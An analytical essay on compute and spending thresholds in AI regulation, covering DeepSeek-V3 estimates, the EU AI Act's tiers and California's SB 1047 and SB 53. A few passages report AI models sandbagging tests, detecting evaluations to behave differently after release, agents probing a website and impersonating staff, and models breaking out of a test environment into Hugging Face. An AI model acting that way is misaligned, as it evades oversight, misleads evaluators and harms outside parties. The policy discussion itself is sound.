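A second method estimates compute from hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by how long they ran, their top speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. In its examples, the Commission uses a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second for the similar H100 and assumes that chips achieve 50% of it. On those assumptions, DeepSeek-V3 took about 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about 50% more than the first estimate. The two estimates would match if the chips achieved about a third of their top speed.

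This difference doesn't move DeepSeek-V3 across any of the three thresholds, but it could move a model that is close to one. The Commission lets providers choose their method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, and expects them to record their assumptions.

The estimate also shows that compute can be a loose measure of ability. DeepSeek reported that the model performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models of the time, and that its base version beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on coding, math and multilingual tests. Llama is dense, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives it 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The DeepSeek model therefore falls below the EU's threshold and Llama above it, even though DeepSeek's did better on those tests.

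### False positives and false negatives

A compute threshold produces a false positive when a harmless model falls above it and a false negative when a dangerous one falls below it. False positives waste money and the time of the few people who can test models well. False negatives are more serious for a law meant to prevent catastrophes, because the developer may have no duty to look for the danger.

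Lowering the threshold would reduce false negatives but could bring in many ordinary models. The Commission's guidelines estimate the compute used for eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, all tiny by current standards. Seven took roughly 10^23 FLOP or more, including the smallest. A duty that applied to every kind of model from 10^23 FLOP upward would fall on small developers as well as frontier laboratories.

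The problem is hardest in biology. Specialized biological tools, such as models that predict the shapes of proteins, generally need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler. The quality of their training data matters much more, and researchers know less about how their abilities grow with compute. Executive Order 14110 tried to address this with its lower threshold for biological models. By July 2024, outside researchers estimated that one model had crossed it.

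Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds suit biological tools at all. A threshold low enough to include them would cover many organizations, and there is little evidence that those above it would be the dangerous ones. For these tools, the kind of data or a specific tested skill is probably a better trigger than the amount of compute.

A law's definition of what it covers can also exclude a specialized model. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the EU's rules for general-purpose models exclude a model above 10^23 FLOP if it lacks general capabilities. That is reasonable for weather forecasting or transcription, two of its examples, but it means that lowering the EU's compute threshold would do little about a narrow model with one dangerous skill.

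### Capability added after training

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much compute, and developers fine-tune the same model so often that recalculating the total for every version would be a heavy burden. They acknowledged that improvements after pre-training could raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They wanted regulators to allow for these improvements when setting the threshold, without adding them to each model's total.

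DeepSeek-V3 fits their description. Its post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip hours, or about 0.2%. But during that stage DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills from its R1 models, so the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 leaves out work on other models that contributed to V3's ability.

Post-training's share of compute has grown since 2024, as developers have put more computing into reinforcement learning. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers thought it took 10–20% of the total by mid-2025, and many expected that share to grow. This weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that post-training compute is too small to matter. Their practical objection still holds, because counting post-training would mean recalculating the total whenever a developer improved a model.

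Changes that other companies later make to a model raise the same difficulty. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model is presumed to become its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Freshfields. The rule gives companies a number, but compute can be a poor measure of a change's importance because a small amount of further training sometimes makes a large difference.

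### Inference and systems of several models

Some capability comes from the time a model spends on an answer rather than from training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before answering and generally does better when it has more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many larger models at coding and math. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly would have fallen outside SB 1047. Other leading developers soon adopted the same approach.

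Ansari illustrates the effect with a hypothetical example in which a capability needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but might need only 10^24 if the model can use much more compute on each answer. If the effect is close to that large for dangerous skills, a model's training compute is a poor predictor of what it can do for a user who can afford to run it at length.

Systems built from several models cause a related problem. A developer may have dozens of small models working on parts of a task in parallel, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a system is safer than one large model just because each part took less training. Two models can be riskier together than apart, such as when one is a capable agent and the other has specialized knowledge the agent lacks. A regulator could add up the training compute of all the parts, but the total wouldn't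 measure how well they work together.

Regulators could try to measure inference as well. Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms for governing inference, divided into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. These include counting the tokens in each request, identifying customers, limiting how fast a customer can send requests and shutting down a running deployment.

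The fifteen include all seven enforcement mechanisms, and most of the gaps are in verification. For example, providers can't yet give outsiders cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, and Ansari estimates that this technology is roughly five to ten years away. So a government could soon require reports on inference, but it would have to accept much of their content without verifying it.

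Ansari assumed a cooperative provider when assigning the ratings. Ansari found none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a provider with the resources of a state, and many become less effective when people run open-weight models on their own machines. The evidence came from four companies' documentation. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five.

Even an accurate count of inference compute would make an awkward threshold. A provider's total rises with its popularity, so millions of recipe requests could use more compute than one long attempt to break into a computer network. Compute per task would be a better measure, but the provider would learn it only as the task ran, too late to inform the decision to release the model. Inference records are probably more useful for spotting misuse of a released model than for deciding which models need a license.

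### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan see these gaps as a reason to regulate companies. Their sample legal text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration. The duties would apply to the company's conduct as a whole, including how it guards its research secrets, screens employees for possible saboteurs and uses its models internally.

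A rule for developers avoids some difficult questions of definition. A rule that applies to each new model has to say when a modified model counts as new. Under a rule for developers, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability it has found in the models it is training, storing or running. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect spending thresholds to need revising less often, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their technology. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the institution behind them fails.

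Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that companies might divide their spending among affiliates to stay below the threshold. But courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be easy to notice. The second objection is more serious. If dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers, a rule for the biggest spenders won't cover them, and they say they have no very good answer to this.

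DeepSeek's report puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it doesn't show whether the company was above or below a $1 billion threshold. It does show that the final training run for a highly capable model can cost a tiny fraction of what the largest developers spend in a year. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek in their warning about company-level thresholds. The warning applies less to AI spending than to headcount or revenue, because a threshold based on AI spending at least excludes a large retailer that has only bought a chatbot.

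A spending test also has counting problems. The sample text covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models with broad, humanlike abilities. Someone would have to decide which salaries, chips and failed experiments count as such work, just as someone has to decide which computing belongs in a training total. Auditors could at least start with company accounts, which are familiar to them.

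The two approaches can be combined. As a possible intermediate step, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a law that regulates the whole company if it has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. One federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, also includes a spending test. The choice of target matters a good deal for licensing, because a license for each model requires a new decision whenever a model changes enough to count as new, while a license for the developer could cover a series of models, with inspections in between. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention this kind of oversight, modeled on that of nuclear power plants, as the strictest option but do not endorse it.

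### Compute to select, tests to decide

The most common way to address the weaknesses of each measure is to use two in sequence. Regulators would use training compute to select the models that need examination, then use capability tests to determine how the law treats them. US environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before they begin a full risk assessment.

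In late 2024, the AI publication Transformer defended this design in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. The article argues that testing for dangerous capabilities is slow and expensive, and that a government relying on tests alone would have to test every new model, which would hurt startups most. It also claims that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. DeepSeek-V3 and reasoning models have since made that claim harder to defend, but the cost argument for a filter remains strong.

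Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and 20 of them are dangerous. A compute threshold selects 50 models for testing, including 16 of the dangerous ones, and the tests identify 12 of those 16. Officials avoid 950 evaluations and can restrict 12 dangerous models, but eight remain unrestricted. Four of the eight were tested and passed, and better tests would help only with those. The other four were never tested because they fell below the threshold, and lowering it would help only with them. In any two-stage system like this, the tests can clear safe models that the threshold selected, but they can't catch dangerous models that it missed.

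Under a licensing law, crossing the compute threshold is enough by itself both to select a model for testing and to delay its release until the tests are complete. That is a heavy consequence for a crude measure, and it is in tension with Heim and Koessler's rule about matching duties to measures. Short testing deadlines would reduce the tension, as would allowing release unless officials object.

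The second stage depends on tests that may understate what a model can do. It is very difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability, because testers may have failed to draw it out. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in the wording of a request can greatly affect the results. Developers can also choose favorable tests, and either the developer or the model may deliberately lower the model's scores, which researchers call sandbagging.

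Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. The two-stage design partly solves this, because a developer that crosses the compute line must test for dangerous abilities regardless of what it suspects. The developer can still put little effort into the tests, so the law also needs rules about who runs them and how much effort is required.

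The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use. A model that detects a test could behave well enough to pass, then behave differently after release. Testers can look for signs of this in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Ansari found that three major providers make this reasoning available in some form, but it may not accurately describe how a model reached its answer.

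Test scores can also overstate a model's ability, because high scores on standard tests don't always carry over to practical tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of AI capabilities. These were ordinary office tasks, though, which are a poor guide to skill at hacking or biology.

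Capability tests also can't be run until there is a capable model to test, however good the methods become. Epoch AI also reported that AI agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff in October 2026, during an outside company's evaluation. The agents reached no private data. If a model could do serious harm during training or testing, the government would need to know before then, when only measures such as planned compute or spending are available.

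A failed safety test is stronger evidence than a pass. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, whereas one that doesn't might still do so with a better prompt or more time. A government could reasonably impose strict safeguards as soon as a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, and still require models that pass to be retested after major changes.

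## How does the EU AI Act use tiers?

The EU AI Act uses two of these measures, each with its own set of tiers. It sorts AI systems by what they are for, and general-purpose models mainly by their training compute. One product can involve both sets of tiers. For example, a company that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model has duties as the seller of the tool, and the model's developer has different duties. The Act calls each of them a "provider", meaning anyone who develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name.

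The Act came into force on August 1, 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) changed several of the dates in July 2026.

### Tiers for uses

| Tier | Examples | What the Act demands | Outside check before sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; apps that "undress" people in photographs | Nobody may sell the system or use it in this way | No approval available |
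| High-risk, in a regulated product | AI with a safety function in a medical device | Technical requirements and a conformity assessment | Often, under the product's own safety law |
| High-risk, on the Annex III list | Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers | Technical requirements and a conformity assessment | Only for some biometric systems |
| Transparency | Chatbots and deepfakes | Tell people they are dealing with AI, or label the output | No |
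| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost nothing | No |

The bottom tier is by far the largest. An FAQ from the European Commission (2025) repeats an estimate, made when the Commission was preparing the Act, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. This slightly overstates the exemption, because every company that provides or uses AI must still take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI.

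The top tier expanded on December 2, 2026, when a ban took effect on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers break the rule if they intend the system to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and they lack adequate safeguards. An image generator isn't illegal merely because someone could misuse it.

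### Annex III and the way out of it

Annex III lists eight areas in which AI can do serious harm to people's safety or rights. According to the National Law Review, they include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The list also covers biometrics, migration and the courts, and it applies regardless of the model's size.

A provider can nevertheless decide that its listed system is not high-risk. *Article 6*, as the European Commission publishes it, allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

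- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgment.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment that someone else will make.

Freshfields gives turning unstructured information into structured data as an example of a task that can be exempt from the high-risk tier. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so most software that scores applicants or borrowers probably can't use the exemption.

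The provider can claim this exemption without applying to anyone. It writes down its reasoning, registers the system in an EU database and can then start selling. National authorities can ask for the reasoning later. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register, which the European Parliament and Council called crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. Providers have had little official help with borderline cases. The Commission was due to issue guidelines by February 2, 2026, but in May it was still seeking comments on the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

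### Who checks a high-risk system?

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself under Article 43 (reproduced in *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

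Biometrics is the exception, covering remote identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, and software that infers emotions. A provider may assess such a system itself only if it has fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority, must assess it. If the system fails, the provider can't lawfully sell it, so the Act does require advance approval for these products.

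Under the Omnibus, if a company builds such a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, responsibility for the assessment passes to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The Commission must then delegate the assessment to notified bodies. This is the closest the Act comes to a license from an EU office, and it covers very few products.

Under the AI Act, small and medium-sized firms could already document their systems in a simplified form, and the Omnibus extends this to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" firms. The European Parliament and Council were concerned about companies that outgrow the smaller category and suddenly face the rules for large ones. The extension partly remedies the kind of notch France had at 50 employees.

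### Two compute lines for models

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A Commission spokesperson called the test fairly straightforward for companies to apply, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The guidelines are not binding law, but the Commission says in *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* that they will guide its enforcement.

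Providers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act itself sets the second line. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* explains that such capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal test therefore changes as the leading models improve, but the number in the presumption is fixed. Over time, more models will pass 10^25 FLOP without coming near the frontier, and their providers will have a better argument that these models lack high impact capabilities. The Commission describes the number as "currently under review" in *General purpose AI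 obligations under AI Act*.

A provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by red-teaming, and assess and reduce its risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Most providers are likely to follow the voluntary code of practice, under which they send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model. Providers that don't sign the code have to explain how they will comply with the Act without it.

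### Notification, rebuttal and designation

*Article 52*, in the same European Commission text, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Recital 112 notes that developers have to allocate computing well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

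When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite meeting the test. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, but the provider can carry on in the meantime, subject to the extra duties.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, test results and number of users. This power could apply to a model like DeepSeek-V3, which was more capable than its compute suggested. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons. Designation lets the Commission cover some dangerous models that the threshold misses, provided officials learn about them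 in time.

### Modified and open-source models

Many European companies adapt other people's models rather than training their own from scratch. The Commission's spokesperson said that companies making small changes should not have to take on all of a model provider's duties. This is why the rule described earlier sets the threshold at a third of the original training compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that the Commission will judge significant changes case by case, so this threshold is also a presumption.

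Suppose the original model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company could use up to about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it before the presumption applied, which is twice the estimate for DeepSeek-V3's entire main training run. If it used 7 × 10^24, it would become the provider of a new model with a total of 2.7 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, if the company doesn't know how much compute the original took, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk.

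Developers that release a model under a free and open-source license, with its weights available to the public, don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Releasing such a model openly creates a practical problem because the provider can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

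### A model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, from plan to market

Imagine a developer that plans to train a language model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and sell access to it in Europe.

| Stage | What the developer does | What an authority can do | Must the developer wait for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training plan | Notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the line | Reject a claim that the model poses no systemic risk | No |
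| Training and testing | Tests the model, reduces risks and guards against theft | Ask for documents, or evaluate the model | No |
| Launch | Puts the model on the market and reports on its safety | Restrict its availability | No |
| After launch | Reports serious incidents | Demand changes, withdraw or recall the model, or impose a fine | No |

A developer can start training before it notifies the Commission. In the data center described earlier, this run would take about a week at a third of full speed, so a developer that began the day it decided to train the model could finish before the two-week notification deadline. Even when notified promptly, the Commission learns about the run but has no power to refuse it.

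Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can examine the model and object before release. The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer before launching, but it must comply if the Commission restricts the model's availability. On the ladder of treatments, the Act therefore combines notification and safety duties with blocking power, and nothing in the table amounts to a license.

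A model that the developer never intends to sell is harder to classify. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer with no plans to release its model could therefore argue that it owed no notice, even though the duty to notify applies during training. That argument is weaker once the model is in use. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission says that a developer can place a model on the market by integrating it into its own operational system, and that the exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

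If the developer then turns the model into a product, the Act's other set of tiers, based on use, applies as well. The developer would have to tell users of a chatbot that they are talking to a machine. It could assess a hiring tool itself, but an emotion-recognition tool would probably need an outside certificate. That requirement depends on the product's use, so it would apply even if the underlying model were a thousand times smaller.

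### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

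The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties. The office has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

In September, a journalist asked the Commission what it could do about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, and that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The threat alone may influence a company that wants to keep selling in Europe, but sending questions is a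 much milder step than taking a model off the market.

Officials must also learn of a problem before they can use their blocking power. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 staff that month. A unit that small will probably examine some new frontier models late or not at all.

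### The postponed rules for high-risk uses

The high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026 for Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The Omnibus moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Technical standards were late, and many countries had not set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act relies on. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing.

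The new dates also encourage early launches. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them. A significant design change ends this protection, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A company that would find compliance expensive therefore has a reason to release its product before December 2027 and then leave the design alone, even if changing it would make it safer.

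### Fixed categories and self-certification

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) summarizes criticisms of the Act by two legal scholars. Ebers argues that the risk categories are predefined and inflexible, and that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. Wachter argues that industry lobbying produced broad exceptions in Article 6(3).

The Commission can amend Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, change the four conditions in Article 6(3) and extend outside assessment to more areas, so calling the Act "inflexible" is a little harsh. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to each change, and can extend that to six. The Commission has more flexibility with models, which it can designate individually. It has no similar power for uses, so a harmful kind of system that is missing from Annex III stays out of the high-risk tier until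 someone amends the list.

The EU defends self-assessment mainly on grounds of capacity. According to the recitals, professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with the different risks of AI, so it was appropriate to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The delays since then support this argument. If every Annex III system had needed a certificate, companies would have been applying to bodies that in many countries didn't yet exist. However, the missing standards are a problem for self-assessment too, because without them a provider has to decide for itself what the Act's general wording requires.

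Levy and Perl think that outside assessors would face the same difficulty, because the Act never says how much risk is acceptable. Aviation rules allow the most critical functions to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl want an authority to set a comparable limit for each AI system, and they propose a statistical test to check whether the system stays within it. Their method suits an automatic brake better than a hiring tool, because people disagree about what counts as a failure in hiring. The method also doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

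Article 6(3) seems to me the weakest point in the use tiers, because a provider that wrongly exempts itself avoids nearly all the high-risk duties.

Registration helps officials by giving them a list of the companies that have registered. But a provider that decides its system falls outside Annex III altogether doesn't have to register it.

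## How do California and other US states use thresholds?

US states have required less of frontier developers than the EU has. California's SB 1047, the most demanding state bill to reach a governor, would have imposed duties before training began, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but mostly requires companies to publish documents and report accidents. New York and Illinois have since followed that model.

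### SB 1047's double test

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The developer would calculate this cost from average cloud prices at the start of training.

The cost test reassured startups, but it also made coverage depend on the price of renting chips. Suppose a developer rents Nvidia H100s at $2 an hour and runs them at half their top speed. Training with 10^26 FLOP then takes about 56 million chip-hours and costs $112 million, so a model just over the compute threshold also exceeds the $100 million cost threshold and is covered. If the price falls to $1.70 an hour, the same training costs $95 million and the model is exempt, though it is just as dangerous. State officials could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but not the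 cost threshold, which would have risen with inflation.

The bill had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, set at 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of $10 million. Only a company that met both tests would have taken over responsibility for the model from its original developer. In a staff analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much further training. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

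### Duties before training and before release

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included equally serious harm from a model that acted with little human oversight, if its conduct would be a crime when committed by a person.

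| Stage | What the developer would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol that includes a testing procedure |
| Before release, or any use beyond training and evaluation | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records that others could replicate, and put safeguards in place |
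| Within 30 days of first release or use | Send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance |
| Every year | Hire an independent auditor and publish the report, with redactions |
| After a safety incident | Tell the attorney general within 72 hours |

A company that kept its best model for its own staff would still have had to meet most of these requirements, because the second stage covered internal use.

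The bill also banned the use or release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The developer would make that judgment, and an attorney general who disagreed would have to sue. Fines applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a $150 million training run, those limits would be $15 million and $45 million.

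The Assembly committee's amendments would have barred developers, from 2028, from using or releasing a covered model without a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor. A private firm would have made the decision, as with the EU's notified bodies, but a developer that couldn't get a certificate couldn't lawfully have released its model. The committee wrote in June 2024 that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI", which is debatable for its version. The statement was true of the final bill, which replaced the certificate with the annual audit, because the audit didn't hold up release.

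### The limited duty exemption

Early versions of SB 1047 let a developer exempt its own model. Under the March 2024 text, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer could make a "positive safety determination" before training if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, even after later modifications. The developer certified this under penalty of perjury and sent its reasons to a new state office, which didn't have to approve them. A developer that made a good-faith error could stay within the law by reporting it within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it complied.

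An April draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed this the "limited duty exemption". It also loosened the standard, requiring the developer to give "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe.

The exemption made the compute threshold a rebuttable presumption, as in the EU, though there the Commission decides whether the rebuttal succeeds. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22 because developers had to decide whether a model was safe before it existed, but could find out only by testing it. The Chamber concluded that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models.

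That conclusion was too strong, at least for the March text. A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained. It could then claim the exemption after testing the finished model. The Chamber was right, though, that a promise about an untrained model would give little assurance.

The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June. It quoted the Chamber's objection and added that exempting some models above the compute line made little sense, because the bill was based on the assumption that such models were inherently risky. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that the change made the bill more costly without improving safety. Under the early drafts, a company spending $150 million to train a very large weather model could probably have exempted itself before training. Under the final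 bill, it would have needed a shutdown capability, a safety protocol and a yearly audit for a model that couldn't help anyone build a weapon. The committee's position seems better for general-purpose models, because developers would have been certifying before training that a model would lack abilities that often appear only afterward.

### The veto

On August 15, 2024, the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, amended it again in response to industry advice. Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, reports that he removed the proposed state office and the perjury penalty. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Eight of California's members of Congress had also intervened, which Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, calls unusual for a state bill.

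In the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected to the bill's threshold, asking whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computing or on its actual risks. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics similarly said the bill could end up covering routine development while missing small models trained more efficiently.

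Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of the "massive corporations" making decisions that affect public safety. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* lists what he thought the state had lost, including protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons.

Newsom was right that the bill missed small models that could be dangerous, and the amendments had made this weakness worse. The March version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP, judged by common benchmarks. That clause would have covered some efficient general-purpose models, though probably not specialized biological ones. The final version replaced it with the $100 million test. But this weakness is a reason to extend the law, and only a weak reason to have no law. It also doesn't explain why Newsom signed SB 53 a year later,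 since that law uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold and misses small models too. SB 53 differed more in what it required of developers above the threshold.

### SB 53's two tiers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under the law, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025, reproduced by ETO AGORA). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the law doesn't need a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

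Every frontier developer must publish a short report on basics such as intended uses and restrictions when it releases a new model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

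Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights and respond to incidents. They must review it every year. In their reports on new models, they must include the results of their risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that they must send the state any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company doesn't have to write a separate report on a new model if the "model card" it publishes with the release already contains the required information.

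The law doesn't specify how safe a model must be. In an analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that developers only have to say "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could in principle comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

### Three invented developers

Three hypothetical companies differ in revenue and training compute. A retailer with $20 billion in revenue trains a shopping assistant with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A well-funded startup with $40 million in revenue trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A large laboratory with $8 billion in revenue uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

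| Under SB 53 | Retailer | Startup | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on each new model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
| Publish the results of risk assessments | No | No | Yes |
| Report to the state on risks from internal use | No | No | Yes |
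| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | No | Yes |

The retailer has no obligations despite its high revenue, because revenue matters only above the compute threshold. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would go straight into the top tier.

At the prices used earlier, the startup's training run cost about $225 million, so SB 1047 would have treated the startup like the laboratory. SB 53 doesn't require it to write a safety framework, although its model could be as dangerous as the laboratory's. A company that can spend $225 million on computing can afford to write a safety plan, so the usual reason for exempting small firms, that they can't afford to comply, doesn't apply. Even if its revenue jumped to $2 billion in 2027, the startup would stay in the lower tier until January 2028.

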